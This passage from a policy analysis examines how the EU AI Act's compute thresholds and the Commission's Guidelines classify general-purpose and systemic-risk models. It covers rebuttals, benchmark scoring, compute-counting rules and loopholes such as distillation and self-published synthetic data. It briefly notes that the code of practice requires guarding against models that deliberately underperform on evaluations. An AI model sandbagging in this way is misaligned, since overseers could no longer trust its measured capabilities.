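Neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify how many models count as the most advanced. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for picking out the top 10 to 20 models. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission, on its page about the code, describes the chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers".

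These figures are hard to reconcile with the word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2). If about 70 models are now above the threshold, as the pace of 2024 would imply, and 20 of them are among the most advanced, then providers of the other 50 could argue that their models are exceptions. The Commission could accept dozens of rebuttals, which would make the exception routine, or it could keep exceptions rare and leave many mediocre models in the regime. Raising the threshold would avoid this choice, and Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26.

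### What goes into the file

Under paragraph 35 of the Guidelines, a provider should state in its notification what it knows at that time about the capabilities the model has or will have, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that may affect capability, such as the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, data preparation, training techniques, the types of input and output, the tools the model will use and how much text it can process at once.

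Some of these details are more informative than others. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so those two figures add little to what the Commission already knows. They are useful when they are out of proportion, since a very large model trained on too little text wastes much of its compute. Expected tool use can count against a provider, because a model that can run code or search the web can do more than its scores on tests without tools suggest.

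Tamarind would base its forecast on a scaling analysis. It might train small models at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, fit a curve to their results and extend the curve to the planned model, which would use 13 times as much compute as the largest of them.

How much the Commission should trust the result depends on what Tamarind is predicting. Erben and colleagues report that, across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next word in a text, which is what a model learns to do in pre-training. Compute is less strongly related to average performance across many benchmarks, though the relationship is still good enough for forecasting, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

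*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different method. It estimates how well the better models built with a given amount of compute score after post-training, when developers refine a model for reasoning, conversation and other uses. These estimated scores rise steadily with compute. Scores measured right after pre-training often don't, and a larger model can score below a smaller one. When the study combined several benchmarks into a few underlying factors, only the first factor rose clearly with compute.

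Tamarind's best forecast would therefore cover many benchmarks together and predict how well the model could score after good post-training. A predicted ceiling well below the frontier would be much stronger evidence than a low score from the raw model, which would prove little. But the prediction would be based on what other developers have achieved so far, and somebody may do better.

The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. This favours Tamarind, whose model exceeds it by 30%, over a company whose model used twenty times the threshold. But the threshold is now far below the compute used for frontier models, so a company whose model used three or four times the threshold may have nearly as good a case as Tamarind.

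### Combining benchmarks into one score

Benchmark results rarely all agree, so the Commission needs a way to weigh them. The JRC and the AI Office assembled a pool of 15 outside experts to work on questions like this, and according to the European Commission (2025), their work informed the Guidelines. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed a single capability score. Their proposal doesn't represent the Commission's position.

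They tested 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They put the results on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, a statistical technique that here finds the weighted combination of benchmark results that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That combination, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for 69% of the variation. To score a model, they write each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight (2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval), add up the four products and subtract 5.25.

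If Tamarind's model gets 70%, 42%, 50% and 86% on the four tests, its score is 0.80, while a perfect model would get 4.90. After adjustment for how widely results vary on each test, the four tests have almost equal weight, so a simple average would rank models similarly.

The regulator must pick a reference model before a score has any legal meaning. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example reference for February 2025. It scored 0.99, and eight other models scored higher. By July, they wrote, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice.

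Those five months would have mattered a great deal to Mistral. Its large model of November 2024 scored 0.94, and three or four more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap with GPT-4o. No provider could call so small a gap a manifest difference. But o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 2.79, and Mistral would have had a strong case if the same model had been compared with that one.

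The results also show that training compute can be a poor guide to an individual model's capabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the threshold, but scored 0.52. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is below the threshold, scored 1.11. With GPT-4o as the reference, the law would presume high-impact capabilities in Llama but not in Qwen, the stronger model.

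Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether the ranking depended on their choice of benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Dropping any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and keeping only two gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable, but this is little help to a provider like Mistral, whose status could depend on whether its model swaps places with one neighbour in the ranking.

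They describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures, and some of the data are plainly wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as scoring 73.3% on the hard mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. This may be because they filled in a few missing results statistically. They also acknowledge that they haven't fully shown what the combined score means, and that the result depends on which models and benchmarks are included.

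The benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought the best models might already have mastered HumanEval by May 2025, and they recommended updating the tests, the reference model and the threshold every six months. They also wanted to add two tests of longer software and machine-learning tasks, which the demonstration left out. Until the Commission adopts such a method, a provider has to choose its own tests and guess which models the Commission will compare its model with.

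### Models that look weaker than they are

Companies normally want their models to score well. A provider contesting systemic-risk status wants the opposite, and it runs most of the tests itself.

A provider could understate its model's capabilities by choosing benchmarks on which the model is weak, or by testing it with poor instructions and no tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since customers would see the low scores too. That is only partly convincing, because a company could advertise accurate results from an elaborate set-up and send the Commission equally accurate results from a basic one. Their better suggestions are to prescribe exactly how to run each test and to let the regulator's own result prevail if the regulator gets a much higher score using the same method.

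A model's test score also depends on how much computation it uses when it answers. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and they do worse if the tester cuts them short. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last among the 33 models, below Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of its allotted text before giving an answer. That was an accident, but a provider could lower its model's score in the same way by setting a tight limit. The Commission's list of recommended information includes tool use and text length but not computation at the time of use. The Commission can still consider it, because paragraph 39 covers any element that influences capability.

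Further training can make an accurate test result obsolete, sometimes with little additional compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. They add that small models still seem less flexible across subjects than large ones, so a jump on one test doesn't mean that a model has caught up with the most advanced models. If Tamarind improved its model after winning its case, Tamarind itself would make the initial judgment about whether the change was substantial enough to require a new notification.

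When signatories of the code test systemic-risk models for danger, they must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do, including extra computation, tools and fine-tuning. They must also guard against models that deliberately underperform. The Commission sets no such standard for evidence in a rebuttal. Applying the code's standard there too would be sensible, since a provider shouldn't be able to leave the regime with weaker tests than it would have to run inside it.

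Even the code's rules leave providers a lot of discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological-risk evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that what counts as "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. Rebuttals add to both problems, because the Commission has to compare one company's figures with figures that rivals produced using their own methods.

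*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes using compute instead as "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run would put a model in at least a certain tier, and other evidence could only move it up. This would remove the incentive to score badly, but it would also keep every mediocre model above the threshold in that tier, which is the problem the right of rebuttal exists to solve.

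### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

A provider that can't meet the Commission's standard, or doesn't want to try, may be able to reduce its duties while keeping systemic-risk status. Under the code of practice, a signatory can treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and skip some of the most burdensome measures. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, illustrates this with Anthropic's three model sizes. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for the two smaller models.

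The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The signatory must know the reference model well, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions: the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on any relevant quick benchmark, and no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk. Signatories may disregard small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, but they must allow a safety margin for uncertainty.

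A signatory that meets these conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access afterwards. It can skip the report updates otherwise due every six months for its most capable models, and it doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. It must still identify risks, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

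For many providers this is a better option than a rebuttal. The signatory makes the assessment itself and doesn't have to wait for a Commission decision. It compares its model with a reference model whose risks are acceptable and which may be years old, so it doesn't need to show that its own model is far behind the frontier. The comparison also covers each model's safety mitigations. The drawback is that if the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out everything it skipped.

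The arrangement suits established developers best. The code assumes that a company knows its own models well enough to use them as references, so OpenAI could in principle use GPT-4o. If Tamarind has no earlier model, it would need another company's model and all the information required for a full risk assessment. It could get the parameters from a downloadable model, but perhaps not the details of training and safety work.

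Samwald and colleagues offer newcomers a more useful exemption in the code's security rules. A model is exempt from the measures against theft and unauthorised access if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Tamarind could claim this exemption as soon as a more capable downloadable model appeared, without having to manifestly call anything into question.

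## Which computation counts towards the threshold

If a model's training compute never exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its provider has no presumption to rebut. Whether the total exceeds that figure depends partly on how the Commission counts compute, and the Commission can change its counting rules without amending the threshold in the Act.

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training but doesn't define what that includes. Recital 111 includes computation used for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning (further training that refines or specialises the model) and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model).

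In the annex to its Guidelines, the European Commission turned the recital into a general rule that a provider should count all computation contributing to the model's capabilities. It gave examples because it thought techniques change too quickly for a complete list to be possible.

Some of these examples involve a model other than the one being sold. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "parent", which is usually larger. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. Developers can also merge models by combining their weights, which make up most of their parameters.

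| Computation | Does it count? | The Commission's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directly updating the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes to capabilities |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed the discarded samples to find the good ones |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
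| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may look the same as other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They only diagnose |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None |
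| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None |

The stated reasons are sensible but incomplete. Testing a finished model doesn't improve it, and nobody can tell which web pages were written by a machine. The silence about parent and reward models is harder to understand, since both affect what the finished model can do. The Commission may have been thinking of companies that distil someone else's model and can't find out how much compute was used to train it.

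### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers can choose their own method, and the annex describes two. The hardware-based approach uses the formula C = N × L × H × U. C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak they achieve.

Suppose Tamarind trains a second, smaller model on 4,096 chips for 45 days, or 3,888,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, and runs at 40% of that peak. The total is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

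The architecture-based approach counts the operations the model requires, regardless of the chips used. For many language models, the annex gives the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Tamarind's smaller model has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula also gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

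Repeated data counts every time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so the Commission entered about 10 trillion tokens in the formula. Every operation also counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so a company can't reduce its total by switching to a lower precision.

The two methods rarely agree as closely as they do here, mostly because utilisation (U) is difficult to determine. The Commission assumed 50% in its own examples. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, gives 21% for pre-training, 14% for training on long texts and well under 10% for post-training, when chips spend much of their time waiting. *Thomson* (2026) applied the Commission's formula to each training stage of another language model, using utilisation figures measured on a smaller version, and got a total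 of about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This was 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. Both models are so far below 10^25 FLOP that the choice of utilisation figure had no legal effect, but it could easily decide the status of a model near the threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both estimates, so that the regulator could look for discrepancies. The Commission lets providers choose one.

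The shortcut formula also doesn't cover every model. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if P counts only active parameters and 5.4 × 10^25 if it counts all of them. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft released for comment in April 2025, defined P as active parameters. In the final text, the Commission defines P as all parameters but restricts the formula to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A provider that overlooked this restriction would overstate the example model's compute fifteenfold.

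The formula also undercounts computation on long texts, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the others. The Commission allows the formula if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the text length in tokens, a condition that almost every language model meets. The condition looks like a mistake, since the usual derivation compares text length with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model with layers 8,192 numbers wide, the missing work adds about 8% at a text length of 8,192 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, it can exceed everything the formula counts. Most pre-training uses shorter texts, so the effect on the total is usually modest, but it grows as developers do more training on long chains of reasoning.

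### How synthetic data can put a model over the threshold

At 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, Tamarind's smaller model seems to be below the threshold. But suppose that 5 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic, and that an existing model with 400 billion parameters generated them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the model isn't being trained. The synthetic data therefore takes about 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, to generate.

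If Tamarind keeps the data private, it has to add this compute to the total, which rises to 1.03 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. If the data is publicly accessible, Tamarind doesn't add the compute, and the total for the same model stays at 6.3 × 10^24.

Discarded samples can make the gap much wider. If Tamarind keeps only one sample in ten, the larger model must generate 50 trillion tokens to produce the 5 trillion it needs. Generating them takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the threshold even without counting training. The total is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the synthetic data is private. If the data is public, the total is probably still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because the Commission's rule on discarded samples applies only to models trained on private synthetic data.

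*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German lobby register, asked the AI Office to exclude synthetic data from the count entirely. It argued that an entire synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mix, and that developers cannot isolate the compute behind the part that does. The Commission's approach partly addresses this, since a provider that counts the compute for all the synthetic data it generated doesn't need to isolate the part used in training. But excluding synthetic data would have been difficult to reconcile with recital 111, which explicitly names synthetic data generation.

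The draft had counted synthetic data whether or not it was public. It also allowed reasonable estimates when a company bought data or used another developer's model, because the company might not know how many samples the supplier had rejected. The final text replaces that passage with a general error margin, but the problem remains. If Tamarind doesn't know whether its supplier kept one sample in five or one in ten, its estimate for the data could be wrong by a factor of two.

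The line between a discarded sample and a failed experiment is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the larger model generates the 50 trillion tokens in 50 equal batches. If Tamarind keeps a tenth of each batch, all 50 count. If it keeps five whole batches and describes the other 45 as failed experiments, it could claim that only five count, which would cut the added compute from 4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would have good grounds to object, but it would first have to find out how Tamarind had organised the work.

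### The 30% error margin

The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider judges, to the best of its ability, to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin is generous because providers have to estimate before training, when they don't yet know how efficiently their chips will run or how much data they will throw away.

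If Tamarind reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, the true value could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could therefore describe a model that is over the threshold. Equally, Tamarind's first model, estimated at 1.3 × 10^25, might have used 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

The draft was much stricter, though it measured something slightly different. It presumed that an approximation was valid if the final result changed by less than 5%. If 5% had been the overall margin, the true figure behind a reported 9.0 × 10^24 could have been at most 9.45 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

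The threshold stays at 10^25 despite the 30% margin. A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 can't report 8.5 × 10^24 just because the two figures are within 30% of each other. It must also still monitor compute during training. But a provider can choose its method, and if one reasonable method gives 9.5 × 10^24 and another gives 1.05 × 10^25, the annex doesn't oblige it to use the higher figure. A provider that wants to stay out of the regime will presumably choose the lower one. This is a good argument for the double reporting that Erben and colleagues wanted.

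### One model from pre-training onwards

The Commission treats the start of the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. Computation used in later work by the provider, or by others on its behalf, counts towards the same model's total. Different rules apply when an independent company modifies the model.

Suppose Tamarind uses only public data for its smaller model, so the total at release is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Tamarind then improves the model's reasoning in three rounds of training of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. After two rounds the total is 9.3 × 10^24, and during the third it passes 10^25. The model becomes a systemic-risk model perhaps a year after Tamarind starts selling it, although no single step came close to the threshold.

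If Tamarind instead trained a replacement from scratch with another 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the count would start again at zero. The company would have used 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than in the first case, but neither model would cross the threshold. Starting the second run from the first model's weights would not avoid the threshold, because the compute used to train those weights would also count.

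Under the draft, the AI Office would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the threshold, roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider would have had to prepare separate documentation and a risk assessment for it, but this wouldn't have restarted the compute total from zero, because the draft also counted the compute behind earlier weights. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version applies this sort of test only to downstream companies.

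The single-model rule makes sense for updates in sequence, but the Guidelines don't settle how it applies when a provider develops several versions in parallel. If Tamarind makes a coding version, a medical version and a chat version from the same base, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for each, no version has benefited from more than 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But if all three belong to one model, under a literal reading the three branches are added together, for a total of 1.08 × 10^25. It would be more sensible to give each version its own total, since the medical training did not improve the coding version, and the general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities supports this.

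Recital 111 also refers to activities "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release shouldn't count. The Commission could reply that each updated version has its own deployment. That reply is persuasive, because otherwise a company could release a half-finished model and do the rest of the training afterwards without it counting towards the threshold.

The industry paper warned that adding a modification's compute to the original model's could discourage minor safety improvements when a model is just below the threshold. The warning was about downstream companies, but a provider with a running total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has the same incentive to skip such improvements. Few models will be in this position, because safety training usually takes little compute, and a provider that close to the threshold can hardly count on staying below it anyway.

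The rule on which computation counts matters more as developers shift effort away from pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. With that share, a model pre-trained with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would reach a total of 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. In its draft guidelines, the AI Office assumed that pre-training made up the vast majority of the compute and asked providers to estimate only that part in advance. The final guidelines require providers to estimate the total in advance.

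### Distillation

Now suppose that Tamarind trains the 400-billion-parameter model itself, on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. Tamarind never releases this model, but distils it into the 70-billion-parameter one and sells that. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) described this manoeuvre months before the Guidelines appeared and called the hidden larger model an "incognito" model. The draft Guidelines' counting rules didn't mention distillation. In the final text, the Commission expressly excludes the compute used to train the larger model from the smaller model's total.

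However, the exclusion covers only training the parent, not running it. If the parent generates 5 trillion tokens of private text for the student, Tamarind still has to count the 4 × 10^24 FLOP this takes. In another common form of distillation, the student is trained on the parent's predictions for every token in its training data. Producing those predictions for 15 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the general rule applies, as it seems to, that alone would put the student over the threshold.

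The result also depends on the student's starting weights. Developers sometimes make a student by cutting parts out of the parent and retraining what remains. Because that student starts from existing weights, Tamarind would have to count the parent's 3.6 × 10^25. Tamarind would not have to add this for a student that starts from random weights, even if the two students end up equally capable.

Under the single-model rule, Tamarind's student might count as part of the same model as its parent and share its status. The Commission includes distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, similarly concludes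 that distilled and compressed versions must take the original model's compute into account. That is surely right for compressed versions, which are the same model stored less precisely, but it is hard to reconcile with the annex for a student with its own pre-training run. Such a student is better treated as a new model, because otherwise the exclusion would not help companies that distil their own models.

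An unreleased parent model may still fall under the Act. In its FAQ, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Producing the training material for a commercial student model could well qualify. The parent would then count as a systemic-risk model and its provider would have the full set of duties, although the student would still be below the threshold.

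Companies distil large models because small ones are cheaper to run, so the exclusion will keep strong models below the threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid the law. A good student model is also more capable than its own training compute suggests, so compute is a weaker proxy for capability in the cases where the Commission has chosen to count less of it. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but it would first have to identify the model.

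### Publishing data to lower the total

The exception for public data is easier to exploit deliberately. Tamarind could upload its 5 trillion synthetic tokens to a public website before training and subtract 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4 × 10^25 if it discarded nine of every ten samples it generated. The annex doesn't require somebody else to have generated the data, or the data to have been public for any length of time. It also doesn't define "publicly accessible", so it's unclear whether a site that requires registration would qualify.

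The Commission's reason for the exception doesn't apply here. A company that downloads text from the web may not know which parts a machine wrote, but Tamarind knows what its own model produced. The Commission could fix this by limiting the exception to data that the provider neither generated nor commissioned.

Until then, commercial interest is probably the main protection. Good synthetic data is expensive and reveals a lot about how a developer trains its models, so few companies will want to give it to competitors just to avoid some risk assessments. A company that already publishes its models and data would lose much less. Rewarding that company may even be reasonable, since other researchers could inspect the data it used.

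The total also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the Act's threshold regime does not address this computation, which can substitute for some training. The paper lists four techniques for reaching frontier capabilities with training compute below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute to answer questions. The Commission's rule on earlier weights covers most fine-tuning and expansion, and some reuse. Distillation and heavier use of compute to answer questions remain available as ways to stay below a threshold.

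*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper by the AI company Cohere, had warned that compute thresholds could encourage gaming, and asked for clearer rules on counting. Clearer rules help honest providers, but other providers can use them to find the exceptions. Erben and colleagues expected any definition to encourage designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose. They still favoured a rule that counts computation by default, with specific exclusions, which is close to what the Commission adopted.

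### The rules in 2026

The Commission said it may change its list of exclusions as technology develops, but there is no sign that it has. The official download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025. The FAQ explains the threshold but not how to count computation towards it, so the AI Office hasn't publicly settled how to treat parallel versions, distilled student models or data that a provider publishes itself.

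Enforcement may force the AI Office to take a position on which computation counts. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes that the Office now expects companies to have checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria.

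The Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators have no independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant training run. Erben and colleagues suggested investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but a well-distilled student model would look suspicious even if its provider had followed the annex exactly. They also recommended protected channels for whistleblowers, and the AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool. An engineer at Tamarind who knew that the 45 rejected batches were never really experiments could now report it there.

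## The two thresholds that the guidelines added

The Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 introduced two compute thresholds that do not appear in the AI Act's articles. The first, 10^23 FLOP, helps to determine whether a model is general-purpose. The second, one third of a model's original training compute, helps to determine when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's rules for counting compute apply to both. The Commission calls each threshold an "indicative criterion", meaning a numerical test that normally settles the question but allows exceptions.

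Many more models meet the lower threshold than the 10^25 one. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much compute by the time the Guidelines appeared, and another 126 that might have. Epoch listed 33 models above 10^25.

### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no number, but Recital 98 suggests that a model counts if it has "at least a billion of parameters" and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which the model learns without human labels. The recital doesn't specify how much data is large.

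In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office replaced both conditions with training compute, which rises with the number of parameters and the amount of data. It looked at four models, three with about a billion parameters and one with 3.8 billion. Their compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of forty. The Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

Three months later, the final figure was ten times higher. The European Commission explains in a footnote that several of the draft's examples below 10^23 came from academic groups or research non-profits and were trained only for research. The Commission considered these examples unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It dropped the two smallest examples and added six others. Seven of the eight models now on the list are at or above 10^23.

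The reason is fair, but it shows how much the threshold depends on which models the Commission treats as typical. A model with a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^23 FLOP. About 1.7 trillion would have met the draft's lower threshold. The Commission has in effect defined "a large amount of data", and its definition reflects how companies trained small models in 2025.

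Even the Commission's examples fit the recital badly. The largest model on its list has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the one-billion minimum in recital 98, yet it is the only one below the compute threshold. It was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smallest has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission gives no test results for either model, but it would be surprising if the smaller one were more versatile.

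Whether the list's only image generator exceeds the threshold depends on how fast its chips are assumed to have run. The AI Office originally put its training compute at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that the chips ran at 56% of their peak speed. The Commission assumed 50%, which gives about 1.1 × 10^23, and rounded the result to 10^23. At 46% the model would have been just below the threshold. Nobody outside the company that trained it is likely to know which percentage is right.

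The calculation for the 10^23 threshold is simpler than for systemic-risk models because only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts. A small developer can therefore ignore the compute it used to generate synthetic data.

### A transcription model on both sides of the line

To meet the criterion, a model must exceed the compute threshold and be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A model that only plays chess does not meet the criterion, however much compute was used to train it.

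A speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both parts of the criterion, because it produces text and used ten times the required compute. But the Commission accepts that it isn't a general-purpose model if it can only do transcription well, because the legal definition requires a wide range of tasks. The same applies to models that only read text aloud or only generate music.

The exception also works the other way. Suppose another developer trains a speech model with 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and it can competently translate recordings, summarise them and answer questions about unrelated subjects. It is a general-purpose model even though it is below the threshold, and its developer has the corresponding duties. The Commission states this rule without giving an example. The draft gave the example of a versatile speech model that was general-purpose without meeting the numerical test, but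 the final criterion counts speech as language and so covers that model directly.

The Commission is less careful in some of its other examples. For example, it writes that a model for sharpening images meets the criterion because it generates images. Under the final wording, it has to generate them from text, which an image sharpener doesn't do. The mistake is probably left over from the draft, which referred simply to images, and it doesn't change the outcome.

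A change about computer code could matter more. In the draft, the AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that could fall outside the general-purpose category, because it considered coding a narrow set of tasks. The Commission removed that example and added a footnote explaining that text includes code. It didn't declare coding models general-purpose, but a company that sells one can no longer cite an official example in its favour.

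The draft called the 10^22 test a rebuttable presumption, like the one at 10^25. The new name matters in practice because a developer doesn't have to file anything to rely on an exception. It can decide for itself that its transcription model, for example, is too narrow to count as general-purpose, and not prepare the documentation. This saves work, but the developer gets no decision confirming its view and may not learn that the AI Office disagrees until the Office starts asking questions.

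### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Suppose a company called Sorrel downloads a general-purpose model, trains it further on court judgments and sells the result to law firms. The Act's preamble says that developers can modify models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when a modification makes a company like Sorrel a provider. If every modification did, thousands of small companies would need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

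The Commission treats Sorrel as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This follows the EU's general guide to product law, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls". The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If Sorrel updates all the model's parameters in the ordinary way, using a third of the original training compute would take roughly a third of the original amount of data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, Sorrel would need about 5 trillion, far more text than any collection of court judgments contains. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach the threshold and called the rule "primarily forward-looking".

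The draft had set fixed limits at a third of the relevant threshold, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models. The Commission switched to a share of the original model's training compute because training on the same data takes more compute with a bigger model. Under a fixed limit, a company that modified a large model would have reached the limit with less data than one that modified a small model.

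The change only partly achieves this equal treatment, because the limit also depends on how much data the original developer used. One model on the Commission's list has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion. Sorrel could train the first on another 12 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, but the second on only 4 trillion.

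The 30% error margin for compute estimates makes the limit even less precise. If both of Sorrel's estimates are within 30% of the true values, a reported share of one third could mean a true share anywhere from 18% to 62%. The Commission also doesn't say whether it counts successive modifications together. If Sorrel uses 20% of the original compute in spring and another 20% in autumn, each modification is under the one-third limit, but the total is over it.

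Law firms differ over how strict the one-third rule is. Freshfields writes that a significant change "is assumed" above one third. Technology's Legal Edge describes a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment and notes the lack of detail about what "significant" means. The European Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, which comes close to making the number the whole test. The wording of the Guidelines supports the more flexible reading, because the condition is a significant change and the number is only a sign of one. Sorrel could therefore in principle exceed a third without becoming a provider, or become one with much less. The Commission gives no examples of either case, although it does give examples for 10^23.

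### When the original compute is unknown

If Sorrel can't be expected to know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it isn't.

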